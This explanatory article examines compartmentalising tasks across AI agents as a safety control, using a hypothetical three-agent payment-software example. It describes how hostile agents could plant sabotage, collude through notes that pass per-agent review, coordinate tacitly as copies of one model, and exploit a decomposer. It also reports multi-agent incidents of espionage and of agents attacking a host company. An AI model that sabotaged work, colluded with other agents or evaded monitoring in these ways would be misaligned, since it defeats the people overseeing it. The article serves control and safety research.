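# Splitting information across AI agents as a safety measure, and what it costs the auditor

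## What it means to split information across AI agents

Splitting information across AI agents is a safety measure in which an operator divides a task among several AI systems and gives each only the information it needs for its part. The aim is to limit what an unreliable or hostile system can do. An agent that has never seen the whole task has little information it could use to sabotage it, and agents that each hold a fragment must pool their fragments before they can do harm together. The practice draws on older methods for guarding military secrets, company money and shared computers. It also creates difficulties, many of them for the people who check the agents' work, because dividing the task also divides the evidence.

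### Agents, contexts and compartments

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it turns some of that output into actions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a program the model can call, for example to write a file, query a calendar or send an e-mail.

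In their example, a user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The software combines the request with the agent's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and relevant notes from memory, such as the user's location, and passes the combined text to the model. The model responds with a tool call, in this case to a weather service. The software runs the call, adds the result to the text and passes it all back to the model, which responds with a second call that writes the spreadsheet. The cycle repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the software reaches its step limit.

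The whole of that growing text is the agent's *context*: all the information the agent has before it at a given moment. Apart from what the model absorbed in training, the agent has nothing else to work from, and this is what makes withholding possible. If a fact is not in the context and no tool can fetch it, the agent can only guess. (The guess may be a good one. A model whose training included a great deal of commercial software will have a fair idea of how the next company's software is likely to look.)

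A *compartment* is the set of information and tools that one agent may use, which the operator keeps separate from what the other agents have. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defines complete isolation in its glossary as separation into compartments "between which no flow of information or control is possible". Agents building one product cannot be isolated this completely, because their pieces have to fit together. Some information must pass between compartments, and any route it takes, intended or not, is a *channel*.

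Popular agents may have no internal separation of information. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agent programs (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found that all four put trusted and untrusted data into a single shared context.

### Why an operator would withhold the task

Pirch and colleagues compare an agent to a computer's operating system, with the language model in the place of an ordinary user, whose actions the system must check because the user may have bad intentions. Much of the research they build on concerns outsiders, such as someone who hides instructions in a web page that the agent will read. Splitting information across agents also addresses a less familiar case, where the model itself causes the trouble. An *untrusted model* is one that its operator assumes might work against the operator's intent, either because training gave it aims that nobody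 planned or because someone tampered with it. This assumption is a precaution, and the operator need not believe it is true of the model, just as a bank can require two signatures on a large transfer without suspecting either clerk.

Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, proposes organising groups of AI agents the way human institutions organise people. Research on AI alignment has mostly tried to make each system reliable. Human institutions instead assume that individuals have limited attention and conflicting interests, and rely on structure to get dependable results. For example, auditors check accounts that others prepared, and intelligence agencies restrict what each officer knows.

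Two kinds of harm are at issue. *Sabotage* is deliberately harmful work that an agent presents as ordinary work. *Collusion* is cooperation among agents that their operator has not approved and would not want. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that collusion is easy to avoid, even among very capable systems.

Suppose a company wants to change the software that handles its customers' payments and gives the work to three agents. The checking agent rewrites the code that screens payments for fraud, so it knows where in the system the screening happens. The exemptions agent maintains the list of payments that skip the check, such as small refunds to long-standing customers. The release agent prepares the new version for use and knows the day and hour it goes live. The company engineer who wrote the three assignments is the *decomposer*, the person or model that divides the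 task and therefore sees all of it.

Suppose a flaw in this software does real damage only if whoever plants it knows all three facts. A flaw in the wrong place doesn't affect any money. A flaw that affects payments that still go through the check sets off an alarm on the first day. Without the release time, nobody can be ready to exploit the flaw before the company's routine review finds it. A single agent doing the whole job would learn all three facts through its normal work, whereas dividing the job means each agent learns only one.

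### Need-to-know, least privilege and separation of duties

The security side of this idea took its modern form in the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, demanded strict compartmentalisation. According to the Nuclear Museum, supervisors told workers only what they needed for their jobs, and workers could not discuss those jobs with anyone else. Scientists objected early on that this got in the way of their work. In *Documents from Restricted Data*, the historian Alex Wellerstein describes a memo in which J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, sought a compromise between Groves's rule and the open exchange most scientists wanted. Oppenheimer insisted on weekly colloquia because he thought the scientists could not solve hard problems without them.

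The Federation of American Scientists (2014), in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, credits the wartime atomic bomb project with pioneering or refining compartmentalisation, but reports that the project still gave rise to more than 1,500 leak investigations. That number is hard to interpret, since nobody knows how many leaks a more open project would have had, but it does show that a rule of silence doesn't enforce itself.

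In the United States, Executive Order 13526, which the Information Security Oversight Office administers, currently defines need-to-know as a determination that a particular recipient requires specific classified information to perform or assist in an authorised government function. Seniority alone does not meet this test. The order also uses the term "compilation" for an aggregation of items that are each unclassified. The three facts in the payment example are of this sort, because none is much of a secret by itself.

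Computer security generalised the military's need-to-know rule. Saltzer and Schroeder gave that rule as an example of *least privilege*, their design principle that every program and user should have only the privileges the job needs. Their main reason was to limit damage, since a program that goes wrong can spoil only what it can reach. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) point out in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* that these privileges are hard to fix in advance for AI agents, because an agent's needs depend on what it is doing at the moment. In their system, a language model drafts a short-lived grant of permissions for the current task, and a conventional program checks the grant before any action takes effect. The system blocked the violations they tested without refusing legitimate actions.

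*Separation of duties* comes from bookkeeping. A clerk who prepares a payment voucher may not issue the cheque for it, but may issue cheques for vouchers that colleagues prepared. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended a similar safeguard, locks that need two keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open them.

### Factored cognition

Splitting information across agents also has roots in research on dividing up reasoning. Around 2018 the research non-profit Ought began to study what its page *Factored Cognition* describes as breaking sophisticated reasoning down into many small and mostly independent tasks. This was close to what the AI researcher Paul Christiano called amplification, his proposal to give a person a hundred assistants, give each assistant a hundred more, and ask what the whole tree could work out that one person could not.

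In the basic set-up, a worker in a private workspace has perhaps fifteen minutes to deal with a question. The worker can answer it, write notes, or ask smaller questions, each of which goes to a different worker who doesn't see the original question. For example, to multiply two large numbers, one worker asks others for several smaller products and adds up the answers. The others don't need to know what the products are for. The aim was to answer hard questions reliably through steps that people could endorse one by one, and to collect records of those steps so that a machine could learn to reason the same way.

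By the end of that year, according to Ought's *Progress update* (2018), the software also gave each workspace a time budget and capped the number of characters that could pass in and out. The caps were there to make people break their thinking into small units.

Researchers who worry about untrusted models later proposed the same structure as a defence, reasoning that a worker who sees only one small question has little information to plot with. Researchers have also reused the character limit this way. *Twin Agent* (2026) protects agents against malicious text by letting the agent that reads untrusted material send another agent only a short hint. The design relies on the observation that attacks on the strongest current models require long messages, while the information needed for the next useful step is usually brief.

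It is doubtful how far that asymmetry applies to collusion. An outsider has to persuade an agent in order to hijack it, but two agents already working toward the same goal need no persuasion, and ten characters are enough to pass on a release date. Ought's workers were cooperative and had no reason to get around the caps, so experience with them doesn't show how well a cap would work against workers who do have a reason.

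### Three things an operator can split

Dividing a system among agents can mean dividing the work, the information or the permission to act. These divisions often occur together, but any of them can occur without the others, and they protect against different things.

Dividing the *work* is the most common kind of split, and by itself it gives no security. In a typical arrangement, described in *LACUNA* (2026), a framework for writing agents as programs, a large model plans the steps, a smaller model carries out each one, and the large model combines the results. *LACUNA* notes that without further measures this is "only a routing convention, and a misrouted call still leaks". The framework therefore adds a check on the program itself that prevents the planner from observing content marked as off limits. In the payment example, the company could give its three agents separate assignments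 but let all of them read the same code repository, and each agent could then learn the whole job.

Dividing the *information* means that each agent's context and tools leave out what the other agents know. Waites built a document-writing system that works this way. The Composer agent drafts the text, and the Corroborator checks its claims against the source material. The Critic judges whether the argument is coherent, without access to the sources, so that familiarity with them cannot influence its judgement. The program code withholds the sources, so the system does not rely on instructing the Critic not to look. Waites regards this as the great advantage of AI agents over human staff, who can always break a confidentiality rule. The code prevents only direct access, however, and the Critic still reads a draft based on the sources, which can reveal much of what they contain.

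Waites reports on 474 tasks, in which the Corroborator classed 52% of the drafts it reviewed as containing fabrication. The study shows that a divided system can run at scale and cheaply, at about 29 cents per completed project. It is weak evidence that withholding information itself helps, because the agent that caught the fabrications was the one with full access to the sources. The study also had no undivided system for comparison, used a single family of models, and included no agent assigned to work against the others.

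Dividing the *permission to act* among agents does not necessarily divide what they know. If the company let one agent write the payment change and required a second to approve it, both might see every detail, and the approver would probably need to. This is the bookkeeper's rule, which works because the second party understands what the first has done. *Twin Agent* divides both permission and information. One agent reads untrusted material but cannot take privileged actions, while the other can take those actions but never sees the material directly. If an operator instead let an agent read everything but change nothing, that agent could not plant the flaw in the payment software itself, but it could tell another agent how to do it.

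### The trade in the payment example

Suppose the company has divided the information properly. The checking agent knows where the screening happens but can't look up the exemptions or the release date, and each of the other two agents likewise knows only its own part. None of them can plan the damaging flaw alone. If only one is hostile, it has to guess the two missing facts or get them from the other agents, which have no reason to share them. This protects the company even if it doesn't know which agent, if any, is hostile.

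If all three agents are hostile, they must communicate to coordinate, but their messages can look like the notes careful engineers write every day. The checking agent notes in a code comment which function screens payments. The exemptions agent documents the kinds of refund that skip the check. The release agent posts the timetable. The company's reviewer, who examines each agent's record by itself (*per-agent inspection*), sees three agents doing orderly work. The plan exists only in the *assembled group state*, which is everything the agents together know, hold, plan and have done, including the messages between them.

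Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that least privilege makes auditing easier, because fewer programs hold a given privilege and so fewer need investigation when someone suspects misuse. This is true of harm that comes from a single privilege, including in the payment software. If a stranger learns the release date, the company has one agent to question. But the reasoning fails for harm that needs several facts at once, because investigating a few agents won't explain it. A single agent with all the information that planned the same flaw might have left the whole plan in one log, although a careful one would not have written it down.

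Factored cognition did not have this difficulty, because Ought planned to record the entire tree of questions and answers and study it afterwards. The company can do something similar with a *group-level audit*, which means combining the agents' records and reading them as one, so that the comment, the list and the timetable appear together. But the person or model that carries out the audit then has all three facts, and the company divided the task to keep any agent from having all three.

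## Deciding which harms the split should prevent

Dividing a task protects only against harms that require more information than one agent has. Before dividing it, an operator therefore has to list the harms it fears and work out what an agent would need to know to cause each one. If a harm requires several facts, the operator can give them to separate agents. Dividing the information will not prevent harms that require one fact or none.

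### What a lone saboteur has to know

To do serious harm by sabotaging its own work, an agent has to know what the code is for and which checks it will go through. Many errors in software do little damage, and ordinary testing catches many of the rest, so an agent that plants errors at random will mostly look incompetent.

In the payment company, a hostile checking agent has to guess the exemptions and the release date. Suppose ten kinds of payment might be exempt and the release could fall on any of thirty days. A single guess at both has a 1 in 300 chance of being right. But the agent may have learned in training that companies tend to exempt small refunds and to release on Tuesdays. If that leaves two kinds of refund and four Tuesdays, the chance rises to 1 in 8. Withholding a fact protects the company only to the extent that the fact is hard to guess. Facts that follow standard practice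 are easier to guess, so the company would be better protected if it picked the release day at random.

A saboteur also has to know whether the work is real. Developers test agents on invented tasks, and an agent that plants a flaw in an invented payment system exposes itself without harming anyone. A cautious saboteur would therefore wait until it was confident that the system was real. Splitting the task probably makes this harder to judge, because a small piece of a job contains fewer of the details that distinguish a real company from an invented one, and because a convincing test is easier to build for one piece than for a whole project. However, the uncertainty does not stop a saboteur that is willing to take the risk, and an agent that mistakes real work for a test may do damage it would otherwise have avoided.

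Evidence from coding trials is still thin. *Task Decomposition for AI Control* (Sandoval, 2025) reported that dividing simple programming tasks made models solve fewer of them. It had no safety results yet, and Sandoval expected the approach to be useful on more complex work.

### Harms that one compartment is enough to cause

The exemptions agent can add a thief's account to the list of payments that skip the fraud check without knowing where the screening happens or when the new version goes live. The release agent can put out a broken version and delete the old one, so that the company has nothing to go back to. Any of the three agents can do poor work on purpose, or pass on what it knows if one of its tools reaches the outside world.

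The company can't prevent these harms by withholding information, because the agent needs that information to do its job. The company can instead divide the permission to act, for example by requiring a person to approve each addition to the exemptions list, or it can remove tools that the job doesn't need.

Using more agents also raises the chance that at least one is hostile. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of being hostile, independently of the others. With ten agents, the chance that at least one is hostile is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. The chance that three particular agents are all hostile is one in a million. Compared with giving the whole job to one agent, the company is more likely to have a hostile agent somewhere, though one with less access, and much less likely to suffer a harm that requires three hostile agents. Both figures depend on the agents being independent, which is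 doubtful if all ten run the same model.

Splitting information can increase the harm if whoever divides the task is hostile. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it called GTG-1002 had used its Claude models for cyber espionage. According to *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), the group had Claude divide the campaign into subtasks that looked harmless and gave these to other Claude agents, which carried them out. A model that would refuse to help with espionage can do so only if it recognizes the espionage. The payment company faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Because its three agents don't know the purpose of their work, they can neither misuse that knowledge nor object to the purpose. This matters little if the engineer who divides the task is trustworthy. But if the company gives that job to an untrusted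 model, that model knows all three facts, and the other agents know too little to question its instructions.

### What colluders need

Agents that want to collude have to find one another, agree on a plan and trust one another to keep to it. Finding a partner is risky because an agent that approaches the wrong colleague gives itself away. The search would be easier for a model that could recognise its own writing. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) calls the dangers that could follow from this ability "mirror risks". The paper tests for the ability by adapting the security questions that people use to prove their identity. The model writes the questions, and the researchers check whether it can pick out its own answers. An operator could make recognition harder by having agents exchange filled-in forms instead of free text. But an agent that knows the company gets all its agents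 from one developer may not need to recognise anything, because it can assume that its colleagues are much like itself.

To agree on a plan, the agents have to exchange the missing facts and settle who does what. This is the step a split blocks most directly, if the operator controls every channel, including any that the agents improvise. A split works less well against a plan that needs no new facts. For example, if training left every agent inclined to weaken any fraud check it comes across, the agents could all do so without communicating.

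Trust is a problem for human conspirators because any of them may confess in return for leniency. An operator can try to create the same problem for AI agents by giving some of them the job of finding fault with the others' work. It's unclear how well this would work, partly because of how developers now train agents. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training its agents to work under a coordinating agent played an important role in making them defer to other agents. An agent that defers out of habit doesn't need to trust the other agents to go along with a conspiracy.

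OpenAI reached this view after a group of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test in 2026. The agents coordinated through channels OpenAI had not intended. Anderson notes that they seem to have sought one another out mainly after getting stuck on their tasks. If agents generally do this, it counts against splitting information, because agents missing some of the information will get stuck more often and have more reason to look for others.

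He also reports that there is no evidence so far that any agent tried to stop or report the attack. This is a poor guide to whether ordinary agents would inform on one another. An agent was unlikely to find the group's message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so those that joined were the ones least likely to object. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models with a reduced tendency to refuse hacking tasks.

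### Drexler's argument that collusion is fragile

Drexler proposed a more ambitious use of divided systems. Superintelligent question-answering systems, known as oracles, would help solve the problems of AI safety, and some would check the answers of others. The usual objection was that the oracles would collude to deceive the people asking. Drexler replied that whether they collude depends on how people arrange the systems, and he listed the conditions that matter.

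On his account, collusion is easier when there are few actors and the plan can succeed without all of them. It is also easier when the actors are alike, deal with one another repeatedly, can see what the others do, and all know that these conditions hold. Repeated dealings let an actor reciprocate when a partner keeps its word and punish a partner that doesn't. An actor that makes a single decision, unobserved, cannot check or enforce a promise. Reversing the conditions should therefore disrupt collusion. Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) adds free communication to the conditions that help colluders. It also proposes that competing AI systems draft plans, people choose among them with AI advice, specialised agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, and separate systems monitor the work.

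Drexler thinks these safeguards add little extra work because most of them are good engineering practice anyway. Competing proposals and independent critics improve the quality of answers. Systems that keep no memory from one problem to the next are simple to run, and they also turn each problem into a single decision. Giving each system only the information relevant to its task is natural too, and the payment company is considering this kind of split.

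Whether adding agents improves safety depends on how many of them a harmful plan needs. Suppose that a plan fails if even one critic reports it, and that each critic has a 90% chance of going along with it, independently of the others. Ten critics would all stay silent about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and fifty would do so about 0.5% of the time. Adding critics is a strong protection in this case, even though each one is unreliable. But adding agents increases the risk from a plan that any two of them can carry out, since ten agents make 45 possible pairs. Drexler's list covers this by including whether a plan can succeed without everyone, but an operator who remembers only that more agents are safer could overlook it.

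Drexler also considered a worst case, in which very intelligent systems that are almost completely isolated from one another each work out that others like them must exist and decide to cooperate with them unseen. He answered that systems that clever would also work out that some of the others were unlike them and had the job of exposing deception, so they would see that collusion was too risky or could not succeed. This is reasonable, but a system with enough to gain might still take the risk.

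Drexler wanted to refute the claim that advanced AI systems will inevitably collude, so he only had to show that some arrangements would prevent collusion. An operator has to know whether its own arrangement is one of them. The payment company's agents fit his conditions less well than oracles do. An oracle answers a question and stops, whereas the three agents work on one product for weeks, make many decisions, and can see some of one another's results whenever their pieces have to fit together.

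### Yudkowsky's reply

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that any such arrangement will stop working once the systems are intelligent enough. He thinks twenty superintelligences that want different things would naturally cooperate with each other and leave humanity out, since each would do better by cooperating than by fighting.

Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that designs microscopic machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. Its operators have a second AI check the designs, and this one secretly wants paperclips. The designer doesn't know what the checker wants, but it can commit itself to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can verify that commitment by reasoning about how the designer works, it gains by approving the design, and the two can strike a bargain without exchanging a message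 about it. Yudkowsky also gives a version that needs less theory, in which the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in its design, and the checker can see that this new system would divide the universe between them.

This is a serious objection to relying on critics, because it undermines the diversity that Drexler counts on. Different goals stop two systems from colluding only if the systems can't make a deal, and cleverer systems should be able to make more deals. But the version of the objection that depends on verified commitment requires one system to establish from another's inner workings how it will behave, and Yudkowsky himself says that human-level intelligences can't do this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated in a much more ordinary way, by leaving messages that others could read.

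Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems might fail to cooperate with one another, but he doubts that systems that weak could do anything to protect the world from the stronger ones that would soon follow. Drexler thinks they could, because a system can be excellent at a bounded task in engineering or planning without being the kind of mind that Yudkowsky describes, and people could use such systems to build defences in advance. Much of their dispute is about whether there is a range of ability in which AI is strong enough to help build those defences but still too weak to make secret bargains. The payment company doesn't have to settle this, because the agents it needs to write payment software are useful well below the level of ability at which Yudkowsky's argument applies.

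Yudkowsky and Drexler disagree about whether AIs can usefully check one another, but both favour limits on what an AI thinks about. If someone had to build a powerful AI to design microscopic machines, Yudkowsky would prefer a single system that considered only that subject, with an alarm that went off if it began to think about minds, human or artificial. He considers this safer (though still likely to fail) than a set of AIs that watch one another for deceit, because those AIs would be reasoning about other minds and how to deceive them. Drexler wrote that dividing a broad task among components with restricted abilities could help with safety, although he thought that some tasks, such as translation, need wide knowledge of the world. For the payment company, keeping the release date from the checking agent is consistent with either view. Adding a fourth agent to look for signs of treachery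 in the other three is a sound precaution on Drexler's view, but Yudkowsky's view counts against it because the agent would have to think about minds and deception, the subject he would most like an AI to ignore.

### Copies of one model

The cheapest way for the company to get three agents is to run the same model three times. This removes most of the diversity that Drexler's argument relies on and makes Yudkowsky's kind of coordination easier, since a copy can predict what the others will do by considering what it would do itself. Drexler agrees that copies will give identical answers, including deceptive ones, to identical inputs, and that an operator should sometimes treat them as a single source of information. He adds that limits on communication still work against plans that depend on new knowledge. All three copies may be disposed to plant the flaw, but the exemptions agent can't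 have learned in training when this particular version goes live.

Copies may also make matching choices without communicating. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out. Two people who have to name the same whole number, and can't confer, will often both choose 1. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to AI. What stands out to one copy of a model is likely to stand out to another, so a copy trying to leave information for another copy could probably predict where it would look.

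Experiments on ordinary mistakes give some indication of how alike copies of a model are. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. When researchers asked one model the same question repeatedly, its answers varied randomly and independently, but they all shared the model's characteristic error on that question. Averaging in another copy's answer therefore reduces the random variation but not the shared error.

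Different models also shared many errors. Among the 15 models in the same experiments, the errors of any two had an average correlation of about 0.65 on the more robust measures, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means they always rise and fall together. Averaging the 15 models would have reduced the overall bias by a factor of 3.87 if their errors had been independent, but on one set of questions it didn't reduce the bias at all. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar result for forecasts of 568 events by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers might have appeared in the training data made almost no difference.

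Buying from several developers is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model from Google and one from the company Writer that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although no public statement links the two models. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong. If this continues, models will become less diverse as they improve, and Drexler's condition will be harder to meet for the systems he most wanted to apply it to.

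None of these models was trying to sabotage anything, and making the same mistakes is very different from plotting together. The results bear most directly on review, because a reviewing agent with the same blind spots as the writer will miss the same flaws, whether or not anyone planted them. Nobody knows whether hostile aims are correlated across different developers' models. They almost certainly are among copies of one model, since training gave every copy the same aims. In the extreme case, where the copies are either all hostile or all harmless, the chance of three hostile agents rises from one in a million to 1%, the same as the chance of one. The split then protects the company only by forcing the three agents to exchange what they know.

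Agents that started out harmless can also go wrong together. Anderson is concerned about models that don't generally pursue bad aims but behave badly when something in their context triggers it. Bad behaviour may spread from agent to agent, as it seems to have done in the attack on Hugging Face, where one agent gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue. He cites Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found this kind of spread easy to mitigate at present, but suggests that their experiment may not have reproduced the ideas that would spread among real agents. Many agents may also be affected without any contact with one another if they read the same thing, such as a file in a shared code repository or a popular website.

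For this reason Anderson recommends always monitoring the agents with a different model, ideally one from a different family. The evidence on families is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models with shared characteristics agreed more in their mistakes, while the experiments on numerical estimates found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. Neither measured how models react to a harmful influence in their context, which is Anderson's concern, so his advice is a sensible precaution that nobody has properly tested.

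Separate compartments help limit a bad influence only if the agents don't share its source. The payment company might keep the three facts perfectly apart and still have all three agents read the same coding guide before they start work. One bad instruction in the guide would then reach every agent at once, even if the guide contained none of the facts.

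## Choosing where to cut the task

Once an operator has listed the harms it fears, it has to decide where one agent's work stops and the next agent's begins. Every boundary adds overhead, because the agents on either side can't see each other's work and someone has to tell them what they need to know about it. A badly placed boundary can add a lot of overhead and still leave the sensitive facts with one agent.

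### Where a task divides cheaply

Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions, described the favourable case in 1962. As Waites summarises him, a system is *nearly decomposable* if interactions within its parts are much stronger than interactions between them. In the short run, each part behaves almost as if the others didn't exist, and in the long run the others affect it only in aggregate. For example, warehouse staff deal with one another all day, but they mostly need only the list of orders from the sales office.

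Simon illustrated the benefit with two watchmakers, each building watches of a thousand parts. The first has to start again whenever someone interrupts him. The second builds units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch, so he loses only the unit he is working on when interrupted. With a 1% chance of interruption at each part, the first has about one chance in 23,000 of finishing a given watch, while the second finishes nine out of ten of his units. An operator that splits a task also needs units that someone can finish and test before the rest exists, although Simon's story is about interruptions, not secrecy.

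AI tasks differ greatly in how well they divide. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. In financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator scored 63.1% and the single agent scored 34.9%, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent could read the news while another read the company's filings.

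On planning tasks in Minecraft, however, the single agent scored 56.8%, while teams of every kind scored between 17.0% and 34.6%. In one task, the single agent made a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks into place and crafting the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, so only the third agent did anything necessary. The look-up was instant, and every agent could already see the inventory.

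These splits were not security measures, since nobody was trying to keep facts from the agents. The results show the losses from dividing the work, and an operator that also withholds information should probably expect larger ones.

The cut that adds the least overhead may be the wrong one for security. In the payment example, the screening code checks the exemptions list for every payment, while the release date affects neither. An engineer concerned only with overhead would separate the release work and give the other two jobs to one agent, which would then know two of the three facts. Separating the screening code from the list is still practical because very little information passes between them. They interact constantly, but each lookup returns only a yes or no on whether a payment is exempt. The checking agent can write the code for this lookup without seeing the list.

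### Who makes the cut

The decomposer sees the whole task, decides what each agent sees, and writes each agent's instructions. If it assigns no agent to confirm that small refunds really are small, the product will have a vulnerability even if all three payment agents do their work flawlessly. An investigator who examined those agents would find none of them at fault. Because the instructions reach every agent, a hostile decomposer could also use them to pass on the facts that the split was supposed to keep apart.

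Splitting a task therefore concentrates trust in the decomposer, so it helps the operator only if the decomposer is trustworthy. The payment company has its engineer for this, but people are slow and expensive, and a project that changes every day has to be divided again every day. A weaker model that the company trusts could instead divide the work among stronger, untrusted models.

Kim and colleagues have some evidence on whether a weaker model could do this. In their web-browsing tests, strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one, whichever developer's models they used. Compared with a team of only strong models, the team with a weak coordinator did better with Anthropic's models (42% to 32%) but worse with OpenAI's and Google's. In a separate trial of mixed teams, those with a central coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average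 than uniformly strong teams. A company might accept that loss, but these coordinators only had to organise a search. A decomposer working for security also has to notice when two harmless-looking facts are dangerous together, and a weak model may be bad at that.

An operator could also let the agents divide the work among themselves. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares this with having a decomposer assign the work. Isolated agents each searched an assigned section of code for security flaws, while 45 other agents received identical instructions to search 15 open-source projects. These 45 shared a forum, reviewed one another's findings and chose their own targets. With Claude Mythos Preview, the isolated agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the coordinated agents found 266 using 27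 million.

The swarm found about three times as many flaws per token as the isolated agents. But roughly half of its finds lay outside the core directories where Anthropic had told the isolated agents to look, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token within those directories. So when a task divides well, assigning sections seems to hinder the search within them very little. The swarm's advantage was that it could look where nobody had thought to send an agent. A divided system searches those places only if the decomposer thinks of them.

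Anderson adds that isolated agents can find a flaw within one piece of code, but that real attacks may benefit more from coordination, such as one agent telling another which kind of flaw to look for. Isolated reviewers have the same limit. If the payment company had one isolated agent review each piece, a fault that arose only from how two pieces combined would be in neither reviewer's section.

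### How small the pieces should be

An agent given a smaller piece of a task usually learns less about the whole, but a piece can also be too small for anyone to do properly. Ought (2020) came across this problem in an experiment with human judges. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if every step passed.

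People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the longest arguments, the step-by-step procedure classified 69% of 49 claims correctly, accepting 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. That figure is inflated because Ought chose the settings for combining the judgements after seeing the results. Another plausible setting gave an accuracy of 59%.

The judges' mistakes are more useful than their scores for deciding where to cut a task. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The reviewer had called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. The evidence of their real age was scattered through the review and hard to fit into a 200-character quotation, so a judge who saw one step had little chance of getting it right. Other steps were too large. Ought examined nine false claims that had passed under one setting. In seven of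 them, the judges had faced complicated steps and had also failed to notice that part of the claim had no evidence. Ought suggested smaller steps, but these would not have helped with the claim about the activists. Each piece has to contain whatever its worker needs to judge it. A programming function with clear inputs and outputs meets this requirement, but the question of whether a whole product is easy to use does not.

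More pieces also mean more communication. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. A single agent needed about 7 turns, while their fitted curve predicts about 69 for six agents and 157 for ten. They conclude that, on a fixed budget, using more than three or four agents leaves each one too little capacity for its own reasoning. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) gives a higher optimum of about eight agents for building web applications, but it measures tokens per agent, which can fall while the total number of tokens rises.

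An operator that splits a task for security can use its list of harms to decide how many agents it needs. The payment company has three facts to keep apart, so it needs three agents. A fourth would add messages without separating anything the company wants kept apart.

### What an agent has to know about its neighbours

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tests what happens when agents have to work out what information the others have. Its benchmark, HiddenBench, contains 65 group decisions. Every agent in a group receives the same background facts, which favour a wrong option, and some facts that no other agent has. The right option becomes clear only when the group combines the facts held by individual agents. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

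In one task, four agents choose where to go in an emergency. The background facts make a hill look worse than two towns, one across a bridge and the other through a tunnel. But one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam is about to release more water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts rule out both towns.

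Across 15 models from 2025 or earlier, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. In a newer test by Anthropic, groups of four agents chose between two options. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, but groups running the other models were right only 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Single agents with all the facts scored close to 100%. The best model has closed much of the gap, but an operator using any of the others can't expect the agents to discover what they are missing.

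The agents struggled mainly with sharing facts, not with reasoning about them. When Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything in the first round, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 of the tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%. Instructing agents to share everything worked less well. On three tasks, groups given that instruction scored 46.7%, while a single agent with all the facts scored 73.3%. Discussion helped larger groups less, improving accuracy by about 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven.

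Full disclosure is no use to an operator that wants to keep the facts apart, but Li and colleagues also tried a more limited exchange. Each agent spent two rounds stating one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summarised the strongest evidence and voted. GPT-4.1 rose from 3.7% to 80.0% on the same 18 tasks, and two Gemini models reached more than 70%. This looks promising, but if an agent has only one secret fact, as in the emergency task, stating one or two relevant facts may disclose everything it was supposed to withhold.

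These results suggest that the decomposer should decide in advance which facts will cross each boundary and write them into the assignments, and that an operator shouldn't split a decision that depends on all the facts. At the payment company, the final judgement of whether the new version is safe to release is such a decision, so it should stay with the engineer. The other work needs much less sharing. The checking agent needs to know how to ask whether a payment is exempt, the exemptions agent needs to know the list's format, and the release agent needs to know which files to package.

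Fixing the exchange in advance will work better for familiar jobs. Waites cites the organisational theorist Jay Galbraith, who argued that routine work can be done with narrow channels but that uncertain, interdependent work needs more communication. If the company were inventing a new method of detecting fraud, its engineer would not know at the start what the agents would need to tell one another.

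The company could also tell each agent what kind of information the others hold, without sharing the information itself. This would help an honest agent find missing information, but it would also let a hostile agent know which agents to approach.

### Measuring how much a piece gives away

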